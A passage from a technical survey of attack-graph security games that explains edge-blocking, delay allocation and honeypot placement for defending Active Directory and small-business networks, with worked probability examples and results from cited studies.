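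NP-hardness concerns the worst case, and an NP-hard problem can still be easy if certain features of it are small. A problem is called fixed-parameter tractable if the running time may grow very quickly with those features but grows only moderately with the size of the network. For example, suppose the attacker has a single entry point and the defender can block b edges. The defender must block at least one edge on the attacker's best path, since otherwise the attacker can still use it. Trying each edge on that path, and then doing the same for the best path that remains, takes at most l^b combinations for paths of length l. With l = 6 and b = 5, there are at most 7,776 combinations, regardless of the size of the network.

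This works less well when chance decides the entry point. In *Practical Fixed-Parameter Algorithms for Defending Active Directory Style Attack Graphs*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2021) study an attacker who starts from whichever account was compromised by phishing, and a defender who wants to lower the attacker's average chance of success. The defender may give up on some entry points to protect others, which multiplies the number of combinations to consider by 1,001 when there are ten blocks and five entry points. Their program still solved such cases in about 5.5 seconds on average. They also prove that short paths and a small budget aren't enough to make the problem tractable if there can be many entry points.

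### Using the shape of the network

Active Directory usually follows the organisation chart, so its graph looks like a tree with some extra edges for exceptions, such as a personnel officer who needs a file from marketing. On an exact tree, the defender can solve the 2021 game by repeatedly blocking whichever single edge helps most. This greedy method fails when the attacker has substitute routes. Suppose three accounts all lead to one group, and the group has two links onward to Domain Admins. Blocking only one of those links achieves nothing, so a greedy defender with two blocks uses them on two of the accounts and leaves the third open. Blocking both onward links would stop every attack.

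Two exact methods for the 2022 game allow for such exceptions. The first, tree decomposition, sorts the nodes into overlapping groups arranged as a tree. Both ends of every edge must be in a common group, and the groups that contain any given node must be connected. In the example network with the machines W, V, F and A, four groups in a row meet these conditions: {s, V, A}, {s, W, A}, {W, F, A} and {F, A, t}. The tree width is the size of the largest group minus one, which is 2 here and 1 for a true tree.

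The method works through the groups and drops nodes it no longer needs. It can drop V after the first group, because V matters only as a link from s to A. With the made-up step probabilities from earlier, it records that the route through V gets the attacker from s to A with probability 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 without a block, and that one block removes this route. The running time grows in proportion to the number of nodes but much faster with the width w. If paths can have H different success rates, the worst-case bound contains the factor H^(2w²). For H = 10, that is 10^8 at width 2 and 10^18 at width 3.

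The second method suits Active Directory better. Most nodes there have at most one outgoing edge useful to an attacker. From such a node, the attacker can only move along what Guo and colleagues call a non-splitting path, which ends at Domain Admins or at a node with several useful edges. The defender needs to block at most one edge on this path. The best choice is the blockable edge nearest the end, because blocking it also stops attackers who join the path partway.

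In the example network, only s and W have more than one outgoing edge, so there are four non-splitting paths: s-W, s-V-A-t, W-F-t and W-A-t. If the defender can block any edge, only the last edge of each is worth blocking, which leaves s-W, F-t and A-t. Let r(s) and r(W) be the attacker's chances of success from s and from W, and let each B be 1 if the defender blocks that edge and 0 otherwise. With a budget of one block, the integer program is:

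- Make r(s) as small as possible, such that
- r(W) ≥ 0.4 − B(F-t)
- r(W) ≥ 0.27 − B(A-t)
- r(s) ≥ 0.9·r(W) − B(s-W)
- r(s) ≥ 0.324 − B(A-t)
- B(s-W) + B(F-t) + B(A-t) ≤ 1, with r(s) and r(W) not below 0.

The numbers 0.4, 0.27, 0.9 and 0.324 are the success rates of the four stretches. Setting a B to 1 makes the right-hand side zero or negative, so that condition no longer matters. The best result the defender can get is 0.324, for example by blocking s-W, compared with 0.36 if the defender does nothing.

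The size of this program depends on the number of non-splitting paths, not on the number of nodes. Deleting every node that can't reach Domain Admins also helps. Guo and colleagues (2021) found that only 339 of the 5,997 nodes in one of their test networks could reach Domain Admins.

### Randomised blocking with logarithms

Subtracting B works only if B is 0 or 1. For randomised blocking, Guo and colleagues write the program in terms of lengths instead of probabilities, so that products of probabilities become sums of lengths. The defender adds a length y to an edge by blocking it with probability 1 − e^(−y), and tries to make the attacker's shortest path as long as possible.

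Everything is then linear except the budget, which limits the sum of the probabilities. Raising an edge's blocking probability from 0 to 0.5 adds 0.69 to its length, and raising it from 0.5 to 0.99 adds another 3.9, so equal increases in probability add more length as the probability rises. This makes the problem nonconvex, whereas the gradual hardening problem is convex because every unit of hardening adds the same length. A probability of 1 would add infinite length, so the probabilities are capped at 0.99. The cap has little effect, because a path through an edge at the cap succeeds at most 1% of the time.

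They handle the budget in two ways. One is to guess the total length that the defender can add, solve the resulting linear program, and check whether the blocking probabilities add up to the budget. On the example network with a budget of one block, a guess of 1 adds 0.553 to s-W and 0.447 to A-t. The corresponding blocking probabilities are 0.425 and 0.361, or 0.785 in total, so the guess was too low. A guess of 2 gives a total of 1.263, which exceeds the budget. The search ends at 1.389, which gives the same probabilities as protecting the machines W and A did earlier (0.526 and 0.474). The attacker's chance is also the same, 0.171, about half of what the best fixed block allows.

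The other way is to divide the range from 0 to 0.99 into ten intervals and replace the curve −ln(1 − B) with a straight line on each. Lines below the curve understate the added length, so the defence does at least as well as the program calculates. Lines above the curve overstate it, which gives a lower limit on the attacker's chance. If the two results are close, the defence is close to the best possible.

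### How much randomising helped

Guo and colleagues tested the methods on three synthetic networks. BloodHound's generator, DBCreator, produced R2000 (5,997 nodes and 18,795 edges) and R4000 (12,001 nodes and 45,780 edges), and ADSimulator produced ADS10 (3,015 nodes and 12,775 edges). The tests used only the three kinds of edge in Ann's example, with a failure rate of 0.2 for sessions and 0.05 for the other two. Each trial drew 20 entry nodes from the 40 furthest from Domain Admins. The further an edge was from Domain Admins, the more likely it was to be blockable. The table gives the attacker's average chance of success over ten trials.

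| Network | Budget | Greedy | Best fixed | Randomised | Lower limit for randomised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2000 | 5 | 0.521 | 0.480 | 0.335 | 0.333 |
| R4000 | 5 | 0.376 | 0.373 | 0.179 | 0.176 |
| ADS10 | 5 | 0.448 | 0.409 | 0.303 | 0.297 |
| R2000 | 10 | 0.499 | 0.263 | 0.270 | 0.263 |
| R4000 | 10 | 0.376 | 0.117 | 0.023 | 0.014 |
| ADS10 | 10 | 0.448 | 0.315 | 0.191 | 0.183 |

On R4000 and ADS10, the greedy method did no better with ten blocks than with five. When two separate routes are equally good for the attacker, blocking only one does not lower the attacker's best chance of success, so a method that evaluates one block at a time finds no block that helps.

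In five of the six settings, randomising reduced the attacker's chance by between a quarter and four-fifths compared with the best fixed defence. On R2000 with ten blocks it gained nothing. Randomising always helps a little unless the attacker has no route left or the likeliest remaining route has no edge the defender can block. Otherwise, the defender can move a little blocking probability from the edges it always blocks to edges on the likeliest routes. This lowers the attacker's chance on those routes, and the reopened routes are open too rarely to matter. One of the two exceptions probably applied in nearly all the R2000 trials. The slightly worse randomised figure, 0.270, could come from the cap of 0.99, which leaves a small gap where a fixed defence closes a route completely.

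The integer program for fixed blocking took at most 0.1 seconds in every setting. Tree decomposition took 0.1 seconds on R2000 with five blocks but more than four hours on R4000. It couldn't solve R4000 with ten blocks, or ADS10 at all, which is the smallest of the three networks but the least like a tree. Guo and colleagues also trained a reinforcement-learning program on the tree decomposition. After an hour of training, it found the best defence in all ten trials on R2000 with five blocks. After four hours, it did so in nine of ten trials on ADS10 with ten blocks.

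Here too, the defender gains from randomising only if the day's blocks stay hidden. *A Scalable Double Oracle Algorithm for Hardening Large Active Directory Systems* (Zhang, Ward and colleagues, 2023) considers only fixed blocking, because an attacker can quickly scan the directory and see which edges exist. Against such an attacker, the best figure for R2000 with five blocks is 0.480 again, not 0.335. Randomising makes sense for monitoring, which a scan of access rights may not reveal, but the model then assumes that monitoring stops everyone who uses a monitored edge.

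### What synthetic networks leave untested

Organisations treat their Active Directory data as sensitive, so researchers mostly work with generated networks. Nguyen, Falkner and Nguyen, in *ADSynth*, point out that DBCreator and ADSimulator assign access rights at random and have no tiers, and that their output generally doesn't match the structure of real systems. ADSimulator also has difficulty generating 100,000 nodes, while a medium-sized company's graph can have millions.

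The fast integer program depends on the network having few non-splitting paths, and the experiments don't show whether real networks do. In R2000, 6% of the nodes could reach Domain Admins, while 70% of users in the surveyed networks had a path to the top tier. These measures differ, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that deleting useless nodes would shrink a real network much less than it shrinks R2000. If every user is an administrator on every workstation, as in the networks that SpecterOps describes, one group has outgoing edges to perhaps thousands of machines.

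The failure rates and the choice of blockable edges were also invented. The choice of edges matters a great deal because an unblockable route guarantees the attacker a minimum chance of success, whatever the defender's budget. The game also uses a single snapshot of sessions, which in practice change as people log in and out. Two later studies, which place honeypots instead of blocking edges, use more realistic data. *Catch Me if You Can* (2023) tunes some of its generated networks to resemble a real university's and includes real session data, and *Optimizing Cyber Response Time on Temporal Active Directory Networks Using Decoys* (2024) builds its changing sessions from recorded logins.

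### Larger networks and real administrators

Zhang and colleagues also assume that the attacker commits to one path, but they include every kind of edge and much larger networks. Their version of the double oracle method keeps a list of attack paths. In each round, it looks for at most b edges that together break every path on the list, then finds the path most likely to succeed once those edges are removed. It drops any listed paths that are less likely to succeed than the new one, then adds the new one. When b edges can no longer break every listed path, the newest path's probability of success is the attacker's chance against the best fixed defence. Because the defence is fixed, an ordinary shortest-path search finds the attacker's best response.

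On generated networks of almost 100,000 nodes, this took seconds, while the fastest earlier method took over an hour. It was also quick on data from a real university network with 55,949 nodes and 625,835 edges. However, that data covered only part of the system, and a few removals were enough to cut off Domain Admins. Larger budgets are harder, and some runs reached the one-hour limit.

They also tested GoodHound, a free tool that ranks links by how many shortest paths use them. In some cases, the defender would have had to remove thousands of links from the top of GoodHound's list to break all the paths most likely to succeed, when removing fewer than 20 well-chosen links was enough. GoodHound measures a path by its number of steps, and the path with the fewest steps isn't always the most likely to succeed. It also lists only one shortest path from each starting group, so it can miss links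 that matter.

All these methods assume that the defender knows beforehand which edges it can block. In practice, someone in the IT department has to check whether removing an access right would stop a colleague from working, and checking every edge in a large network is impractical. *Adaptive Wizard for Removing Cross-Tier Misconfigurations in Active Directory* (Ngo, Guo and Nguyen) therefore proposes a program that shows the administrator one attack path at a time and asks which of its edges to remove. The program chooses the paths so that the attacker is cut off after as few questions as possible.

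## Attackers who change route during the attack

In the Active Directory games above, the attacker picks one attack path and gives up when a step on it fails. A real intruder who can't crack the password on one server usually tries another server. An attack policy can describe this behavior because it gives the attacker's next step for every combination of successes and failures so far. An attack path is a simple policy in which the attacker takes a fixed list of steps in order and stops at the first failure.

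With the example network's made-up step probabilities, switching routes can raise the attacker's chance of success from 0.36 to 0.66. The first figure is for the best single path, W-F. The second assumes that the attacker may try every step once and that a failure closes only that step. The attacker captures W with probability 0.9. After that, the route through F works with probability 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. The attacker also reaches A, from W or from V, with probability 1 − 0.7 × 0.64 = 0.552, and gets from there to the database with probability 0.9, so the route through A works with probability 0.497. At least one of the two routes works in that case with probability 1 − 0.6 × 0.503 = 0.698. If the attacker fails to capture W, only V-A is left, which succeeds with probability 0.324. The total is 0.9 × 0.698 + 0.1 × 0.324 = 0.66.

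Switching also changes which machine the defender should protect. The table assumes one perfect protection that the attacker can see.

| Protected machine | Attacker who keeps to one path | Attacker who switches |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.36 | 0.66 |
| W | 0.324 | 0.324 |
| V | 0.36 | 0.506 |
| F | 0.324 | 0.480 |
| A | 0.36 | 0.36 |

Protecting W and protecting F are equally good against an attacker who keeps to one path. If the attacker switches paths, protecting F is much worse than protecting W, and worse than protecting A.

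Hiding which machine is protected doesn't solve the problem either. If every unprotected step always works and the defender tosses a coin to decide whether to protect W or V, an attacker who fails at W knows that V is open and goes in through V and A, so the attack always succeeds. The coin toss stops half of all attacks only if meeting the protected machine ends the attack, for example by raising an alarm that leads the company to remove the intruder.

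### Failures and lockouts

*Security Games with Layered Defenses* (Ling, Černý and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example of when an attacker should switch between controls, which are individual security measures such as a login or a firewall. The attacker can reach the target by breaking either of two controls. The first attempt on control 1 succeeds with probability 0.8 and the second with 0.6, after which the control locks the attacker out. Control 2 allows one attempt, which succeeds with probability 0.7. All attempts take the same time.

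The attacker should start with control 1. If that fails, another attempt there would work only 60% of the time, so the attacker should switch to control 2 and return to control 1 only if that also fails. The order doesn't change the probability of eventual success, which is 1 − 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.976, but it does affect how soon the attack succeeds. After two attempts, an attacker who switches has succeeded with probability 0.94, compared with 0.92 for one who stays with control 1.

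Each failed attempt can raise, lower or not affect an attacker's chance of getting past a control, depending on the control. Ling, Černý and colleagues (2025) list several patterns in *How Deep Is Your Defense-in-Depth?*, an earlier version of the same work. A login that slows down repeated guesses gets harder with every failure. If the attacker doesn't know how strong a control is, each failure is evidence that it is strong, so the attacker's estimate of the chance falls. A one-time PIN that resets regularly stays equally hard. A stolen password hash (a scrambled copy of the password) gets easier to crack, because every wrong guess leaves fewer candidates. When a control gets easier with each attempt, an attacker who has started on it has no reason to abandon it.

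### Too many policies to list

When each route has several controls, the attacker also has to consider what lies behind each control. The usual model is a Markov decision process, in which the decision-maker picks an action in each state, and the state and action determine how likely each possible next state is. The state records which controls the attacker has broken and how many times the attacker has failed to break each of the others.

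Suppose the attacker faces n separate chains, each with m controls that must be broken in order, and each control has q states. The whole system then has (mq)^n states, so three chains of two controls with three states each give 6^3 = 216. In each state, a policy chooses which of up to three chains to attack, so there can be as many as 3^216 policies, or about 10^103. Standard methods find the best policy without listing every policy, but they still have to go through the states, and ten such chains have about 60 million states.

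Ling and colleagues prove that an attacker who follows either of two simple rules of thumb, never leaving a chain or always trying the step that looks best at the moment, can do arbitrarily worse than the best policy. They also prove that a defence built against an attacker who follows the second rule can be arbitrarily bad.

For example, one route might be a single step that works 90% of the time, and the other a hundred steps that always work. An attacker who always tries the step most likely to work takes the long route, so a defender who expects this puts all the delay there. A smarter attacker takes the single step and has a 90% chance of succeeding immediately.

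### A defender who sets delays

Tan and colleagues place a control on each edge of the attack graph. The defender sets ℓ(e), the time that each attempt on control e takes. The chance of success never rises with the number of failures, which leaves out controls like the password hash, and each control locks the attacker out after a fixed number of failures. If the attacker makes n(e) attempts on control e before reaching the target, the attack takes

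T = sum over all controls of n(e) × ℓ(e),

and the attacker gets exp(−λT), where λ sets how quickly the payoff shrinks with time. An attacker who runs out of controls to try gets 0. The payoff is also a probability. If the defender detects an intruder at a constant rate λ, then exp(−λT) is the chance of finishing the attack unnoticed.

Long delays annoy legitimate users, so the defender has a fixed total of delay, set to 1, to divide among the controls. The defender's problem is

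minimise over ℓ the maximum over policies of E[exp(−λT)],

where E is the average over the luck of the attempts.

Like gradual hardening, this problem is convex. The delays don't affect the chances of success, so for a fixed policy and a given sequence of successes and failures, they don't affect how many attempts the attacker makes. T is then a linear function of the delays, and exp(−λT) is convex in them. Averaging over the possible sequences preserves convexity, and so does taking the maximum over policies. The defender therefore again has no reason to randomise. Gradual hardening is the special case in which every attempt succeeds, because T is then the length of the attacker's path.

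Ling and colleagues solved this game for separate chains. Tan and colleagues extended the solution to series-parallel graphs, which are built from single edges by repeatedly joining pieces end to end (in series) or side by side between the same two points (in parallel).

The example network isn't series-parallel. Merging the two edges of s-V-A into one, and those of W-F-t into another, leaves five edges that can't be merged further because the link from W to A connects the two routes. Without that link, the network would be two parallel chains.

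### The index as a buyout price

The solution goes back to a problem about slot machines. A gambler faces several machines, each of which changes only when the gambler plays it, and later winnings count for less. In 1979 Gittins published a theorem that gives each machine a number, now called its Gittins index, which depends only on that machine's state. The gambler should always play the machine with the highest index. An attack on separate chains has the same structure, because a chain stays as it is while the attacker works on another.

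One way to define the index is as a buyout. Take a control that leads straight to the target, where success is worth 1, and suppose that somebody offers the attacker a payment γ for giving up. The offer stays open. One attempt takes time ℓ and so multiplies whatever follows by β = exp(−λℓ). An attacker who tries once, and accepts the offer after a failure, expects

β(p + (1 − p)γ).

Accepting immediately gives γ. The two are equal when

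γ = βp / (1 − β(1 − p)).

A route's index is the buyout at which the attacker is indifferent between trying the route again and giving it up. The buyout represents what the attacker could get from the other routes. If it is below the index, the attacker should keep trying, and if it is above, the attacker should take it. Looking one attempt ahead is enough to find the index because the chance of success never rises from one attempt to the next, so if this attempt isn't worth making, no later one is.

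If each attempt halves the payoff, the indices in the two-control example are 0.444 for the first attempt on control 1, 0.412 for control 2 and 0.375 for the second attempt on control 1. Ranking the attempts from highest to lowest index gives the order above.

For chains of one control each, Ling and colleagues state that when chances of success never rise, the attacker should always choose the control with the highest chance. The formula shows that this rule holds if all attempts take the same time but can fail otherwise. With λ = 1, a control with a 0.5 chance and a delay of 0.1 has an index of 0.83, while one with a 0.6 chance and a delay of 2 has an index of 0.09, so the attacker should choose the first.

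If more controls lie behind this one, success is worth the value of continuing, which depends on the buyout because the attacker could still accept it later. Call this value R(γ), and write c for βp / (1 − β(1 − p)). The index α is then the smallest solution of

α = c × R(α).

### A step that many routes share

Tan and colleagues give an example in which planning with separate chains goes wrong. An attack on control X always succeeds, has a delay of 2.5 and leads straight to the target. An attack on control Y also always succeeds, has a delay of 1 and gives access to twenty further controls, called Z here, any of which leads to the target. The attacker can try each Z once, with a delay of 0.1 and a 0.1 chance of success. The example sets λ to 1.

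Attacking X gives exp(−2.5) = 0.0821. Under the best policy, the attacker breaks Y, tries the Zs one after another, and goes back to X only if they all fail. This gives 0.1769, more than twice as much.

A planner who can handle only separate chains has to represent the network as twenty routes, each with its own copy of Y followed by one Z. On that graph the attacker has to go through Y again before every Z, so each route has an index of only 0.048, and X looks best. An attacker who follows this plan gets 0.0821 on the real network.

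### Two passes over the graph

The method of Tan and colleagues finds the right policy by going over the graph twice.

**The first pass goes from single controls up to the whole network.** For every part of the network, it computes a curve that gives the attacker's best expected payoff from that part when a buyout γ is on offer. The curve consists of straight pieces. The slope of each piece is the chance that the attacker ends up taking the buyout, reduced for the time that passes first. In the example, the pass goes as follows:

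1. One Z is worth trying for any buyout below 0.487, and its curve there is 0.0905 + 0.8144γ. Above 0.487 the attacker takes the buyout.
2. For controls in parallel, the slopes multiply, because the attacker takes the buyout only after giving up on all of them. Twenty Zs have a slope of 0.8144^20 = 0.0165, and their curve below 0.487 is 0.4794 + 0.0165γ.
3. For parts in series, the reward for finishing one part is the curve of the next. Breaking Y multiplies the curve of the Zs by exp(−1) = 0.368, which gives 0.1764 + 0.0061γ for buyouts up to 0.1774.
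4. X is in parallel with all this. Its curve is flat, with a slope of 0, for buyouts below 0.0821, so the combined curve is flat there too. Following it down from 0.1774 gives 0.1769 at γ = 0. Nobody really offers a buyout, so this is the attacker's payoff.

The second pass goes from the whole network back down to the controls. For each control, it computes R in the index equation, which is the curve of everything that must still happen once that control gives way. The index of X is 0.082 and that of each Z is 0.487. For Y, the equation is α = 0.368 × (0.4794 + 0.0165α), so α is 0.177. The attacker therefore starts with Y, then tries the Zs, then X. With only one or two Zs, the index of Y would be below 0.082, and the attacker would start with X.

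A control's index depends only on its own data and what lies behind it, so the attacker doesn't have to consider the state of the other routes. Tan and colleagues prove that in a series-parallel graph, even when a part has several open controls, the best one to try inside it doesn't depend on how good the alternatives elsewhere are. In a series, only one part is open at a time, and in a parallel block, finishing any branch finishes the block. The running time grows at most with the total number of allowed attempts times the depth of the nesting.

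### Where the defender should add delay

To improve an allocation, the defender needs to know how much a change in each delay would change the attacker's payoff. The first pass computes the payoff through a long series of additions, multiplications and comparisons. Tan and colleagues record these operations and go through them in reverse, applying the chain rule of calculus at each one. A single reverse pass gives the effect of every delay.

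In the example, extra delay on Y lowers the attacker's payoff at a rate of 0.177 per unit, and extra delay on X at a rate of 0.0005. A defender who drew the twenty separate routes would expect the attacker to use X and would slow it down, which would barely lower the payoff. Moving about 0.38 units of delay from X to Y lowers the payoff from 0.177 to 0.121. At that point the two controls have equal indices, so moving more would only make X the better place for the attacker to start.

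Drawing copies can also overstate the attacker's payoff. Splitting the admin server A into one copy behind W and another behind V would make the example network series-parallel, but an attacker locked out at one copy would get new attempts at the other.

The defender starts with equal delays and improves them by regret matching. In every round, the method finds the attacker's best policy and the effect of each delay. For each control, it keeps a running score of how much better the defender would have done by putting all the delay there, then divides the delay in proportion to the positive scores. The average allocation over all rounds approaches the optimum, but halving the guaranteed error takes four times as many rounds.

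### How fast the exact method is

The two-pass method computed the indices for each test network in under 15 seconds, while a standard solver for Markov decision processes did not finish within 15 minutes on any of them.

Tan and colleagues also compared their exact gradients with estimates from simulated attacks, using regret matching for both. The table gives each method's average time, in minutes, to reach the same nearly optimal payoff on one processor core and on eight. The last two networks come from published attack trees, and the others are synthetic.

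| Network | Controls | Simulation, 1 core | Simulation, 8 cores | Exact, 1 core | Exact, 8 cores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly series | 450 | 305 | 104 | 240 | 71 |
| Mixed | 600 | 652 | 356 | 130 | 53 |
| Mostly parallel | 450 | 131 | 140 | 354 | 161 |
| Password-protected file | 11 | 82 | 77 | 32 | 15 |
| Administrator privileges | 12 | 270 | 232 | 21 | 11 |

The small networks take a long time because their controls allow about 10,000 attempts in total. Simulation did better only on the mostly parallel network. That network has so many routes that almost every attack succeeds, so the simulated results vary little and a few simulations give a good estimate.

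The method of Ling and colleagues covers only separate chains. On these, the newer method took 0.79 minutes for 20 controls, compared with 1.23 for theirs, and 64 minutes for 400 controls, compared with 299. Both methods are exact, so the only gain on these chains is in time.

### When the attacker needs every branch

An attacker needs to finish only one branch of a parallel block, but some attacks require finishing every branch, like the database that requires both a password and a connection. The attacker then has to choose which branch to start with. The best choice can depend on the value of the alternatives elsewhere, so a single number for each control is no longer enough to determine it. Tan and colleagues prove that finding the attacker's best policy is NP-hard in networks that contain both kinds of block.

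The proof uses a number puzzle with no known fast solution, in which k of 2k whole numbers must be chosen so that they add up to exactly half the total. The network has a pair of controls for each number, and the attack succeeds once the attacker breaks both controls in any pair.

1. The chances are such that an attacker whose first attempt on a pair fails should never return to it, while one whose first attempt succeeds should go straight on to the other control. Each pair therefore comes down to one decision, which control to try first.
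2. One extra control ranks between the two options. The attacker tries the pairs started one way before it, and the pairs started the other way after it. The best policy puts exactly k pairs in each group.
3. Each pair multiplies the value of whatever comes later by a factor that contains 1 + εw, where w is the pair's number and ε is tiny. Multiplying several such factors gives roughly 1 + ε times the sum of the numbers, and the attacker's payoff is highest when the chosen sum is as close as possible to half the total.

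A fast method for computing the best payoff would therefore solve the puzzle. The problem is only weakly hard, so there may still be methods that are fast when the numbers involved are small. Tan and colleagues note that such networks are also hard for the attacker to exploit optimally. This helps the defender only a little, because an attacker can do damage with a policy that is good but not optimal, while the defender wants a limit that no policy exceeds.

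### Learned attackers in Active Directory

Active Directory graphs are generally not series-parallel, so researchers use approximation. *Defending Active Directory by Combining Neural Network Based Dynamic Program* (Goel, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) studies an attacker who can try each edge only once. An attempt can succeed, fail, or lead to detection, which ends the attack. After a failure, the attacker may try any other edge that starts from a node already captured. The defender blocks up to five edges, and the attacker can see which ones are blocked.

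This model is close to that of Tan and colleagues, because a detection chance of d per attempt has the same effect as a delay ℓ for which exp(−λℓ) = 1 − d. On a series-parallel graph with a lockout after one attempt, the index rule would therefore find this attacker's best policy exactly.

Goel and colleagues prove that on general graphs, even computing the attacker's chance of success is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions of an NP problem. Their proof uses the problem of finding the probability that two points in a network with unreliable links stay connected. The 0.66 for the example network is a probability of this kind, because without detection the attacker can try every step and succeeds if the working steps connect s to t. The defender's problem is also #P-hard, even with a single block.

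Each edge is untried, broken or failed, so a graph with m edges can have 3^m states. Goel and colleagues reduce this by treating each non-splitting path as one edge. The example network then has four edges instead of seven, and at most 81 states instead of 2,187. Large networks still have too many states, so they train a neural network to estimate the attacker's chance of success from any state. They train it to output 1 once the attacker reaches Domain Admins and 0 once every final step into Domain Admins has failed. For all other states, training moves each estimate towards the value of the best next step, averaged over that step's possible outcomes.

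The defender uses an evolutionary search. It keeps 100 blocking plans, makes new ones by changing or combining old ones, and uses the neural network to score them. It also discards plans that resemble the others, so the neural network trains on a wide range of situations. Training and search alternate for 100 rounds.

*Co-Evolutionary Defence of Active Directory Attack Graphs via GNN-Approximated Dynamic Programming* keeps this scheme but uses a graph neural network, which takes the shape of the attack graph into account. On networks with 500 computers, where an exact calculation is still possible, the best five blocks leave the attacker an average chance of success of 86.32%, compared with 86.40% for the blocks found with the graph network and 86.58% for those found with the 2023 method.

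Nobody can compute the optimum on larger networks, so both studies compare defences by simulating the learned attacker. The table gives that attacker's average success rate, in percent, after five blocks.

| Computers | Attacker model | Search that keeps plans varied | Search by score alone | Greedy blocking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2023 network | 42.14 | 43.04 | 52.35 |
| 1,000 | 2025 graph network | 45.82 | 45.95 | 51.19 |
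| 2,000 | 2023 network | 33.51 | 34.62 | 40.01 |
| 2,000 | 2025 graph network | 37.82 | 38.68 | 43.59 |

Both searches clearly beat greedy blocking, but keeping the plans varied helps only a little. Apart from sampling error, the true risk is at least as high as the table shows, because a learned attacker can't do better than the best possible one. In one setting with 500 computers, the 2023 attacker succeeded 87.96% of the time against a defence that the best attacker would have beaten 90.49% of the time. With the graph network, the gap there was only 0.04 points. The 2025 attacker's higher success rates on the larger networks may therefore mean that the 2023 attacker missed good moves, not that the earlier defences were stronger.

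Training is also slow. Each run of the 2025 method on the larger networks took 28 to 41 hours. In the 2023 experiments, about 3% of runs never converged to a usable estimate.

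## Honeypots and intruders whose position is unknown

The attackers in the previous section learned from their failures, but they knew the network and could see the defender's blocks and delays. In practice, an attacker may not know which machines are real, and a defender may not know whether an intruder is already inside the network or how far they have gotten.

### Fake machines among real ones

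Staff have no reason to use a honeypot, so anyone who connects to one is probably an intruder. In *Optimal Network Security Hardening Using Attack Graph Games*, Durkota, Lisý and colleagues (2015) study where a defender should put honeypots when attackers expect them.

Their defender copies existing machines and fills the copies with useless data. Machines that run the same services and have the same connections form one host type. The attacker knows how many machines of each type the network has and how many of them are honeypots, but can't tell which ones. Suppose a type has y real machines and x honeypots. An attacker who picks one of them at random hits a honeypot with probability x/(x + y). The attacker then stays with that machine, because trying another of the same type would bring no extra reward and a new risk. If one attack step touches several new types at once, every pick has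 to be real, so the chance of hitting a honeypot is

h = 1 − (product of y/(x + y) over the types touched for the first time).

With honeypots in the network, a step that normally works with probability p has three possible outcomes. The attacker hits a honeypot with probability h, which ends the attack. The step succeeds with probability p(1 − h) and fails with probability (1 − p)(1 − h).

Honeypots work best as copies of rare machines. One honeypot copy of a single database catches the attacker half the time, two copies two-thirds of the time, and three copies three-quarters of the time. One honeypot added to twenty identical workstations catches the attacker only one time in 21.

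### The attacker's best policy

In a small example from the same work, the attacker gains 100 for getting inside a network and another 1,000 for taking over its database. The attacker can get in by emailing malware, which works with probability 0.23 and costs 2, or by using an exploit against the firewall, which works with probability 0.27 and costs 5. Once inside, the attacker can use a remote exploit on the database (probability 0.45, cost 5) or guess its password (probability 0.21, cost 9). Guessing requires a dictionary, which costs 11 to make.

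The best policy comes from working backwards:

1. With a dictionary ready, guessing is worth 0.21 × 1,000 − 9 = 201. Making the dictionary first reduces this to 190.
2. The remote exploit, with guessing as the fallback, is worth 0.45 × 1,000 + 0.55 × 190 − 5 = 550.
3. Getting inside is therefore worth 100 + 550 = 650, and attacking the firewall is worth 0.27 × 650 − 5 = 170.
4. Sending the email first, with the firewall as the fallback, is worth 0.23 × 650 + 0.77 × 170 − 2 = 279.

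The email comes first, although it is less likely to work, because its cost is so low. Durkota and colleagues prove a general rule for such choices. Among steps with the same effect, the attacker should start with the one that has the highest ratio of success probability to cost. If several steps must all succeed, the attacker should start with the one that has the highest ratio of failure probability to cost, so that a failing attack ends early and at low cost.

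The rule doesn't cover steps that might touch a honeypot. Suppose the example network has one real machine of each type, and the defender adds a single copy.

| Machine copied | Attacker's first step | Attacker's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| None | Email | 279 |
| Workstation that receives the email | Firewall | 223 |
| Firewall | Email | 211 |
| Database | Email | 157 |

Adding a fake workstation makes the attacker try the firewall before the email instead of after it, because a failed attempt on the firewall leaves the email available, while reaching a honeypot ends the attack.

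On larger attack graphs, the program searches through the possible sequences of steps, stores the value of each situation it meets, and skips branches that can't beat the best policy found so far. For a network with 36 possible attack actions, it took just under seven minutes, compared with more than half an hour for a general-purpose planner. To find the defender's best choice, the program tries every allocation of honeypots, finds the attacker's best policy against each, and adds the expected damage to the cost of the honeypots. The defender chooses the allocation with the lowest total. With seven host types, there are 1,716 ways to place up to six honeypots and 888,030 ways to place up to twenty, so reusing stored results is important here too.

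### Half a protection

The value of a honeypot on the network with machines W, V, F and A follows from the previous section's figures. With the made-up step probabilities, an attacker who may try every step once succeeds with probability 0.66. The defender adds one copy of one machine, and the attack ends if the attacker touches the copy.

| Machine copied | Attacker's chance of success |
|---|---|
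| V | 0.583 |
| F | 0.570 |
| A | 0.510 |
| W | 0.492 |
| The database, t | 0.330 |

Each of the first four figures is the average of the attacker's chances of success when the defender fully protects that machine and when the defender protects nothing. The attacker tries the copied machine only after every other route has failed. Half the time the attacker then picks the real machine and does as well as if there were no honeypot. Otherwise the attacker picks the fake one and has gained only what the other routes offered. So one copy of a single machine lowers the attacker's chance by exactly half as much as full protection would, as long as the attacker loses nothing by trying the other routes first.

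Copying the database is best here because every attack has to touch it and nothing else on the network has any value.

### A small business with six honeypots

The main case study of Durkota and colleagues models a typical small business with a server, a VPN machine, a database and several groups of workstations. The database is worth 5,000 to both attacker and defender, the server 2,500, the VPN machine 2,000 and a workstation 1,000. A honeypot costs the defender 2% of the value of the machine it copies, because valuable machines are harder to imitate.

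A defender with one honeypot does best to copy the server, even though the database is worth twice as much, because the server is a bottleneck on the way to the database. To simplify, assume that the attacker always takes the server and then the database, and that every step works. Without honeypots, the defender loses 7,500. A copy of the server stops half of all attacks before they do any damage, which cuts the expected loss to 3,750. A copy of the database saves the database only half the time, so the expected loss is 5,000, and it costs twice as much as a copy of the server.

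The second honeypot copies the VPN machine, which is another bottleneck, and only the third copies the database. (The allocation printed under the heading of five honeypots contains six: two databases, two servers, a VPN machine and a workstation. The heading is probably a misprint.)

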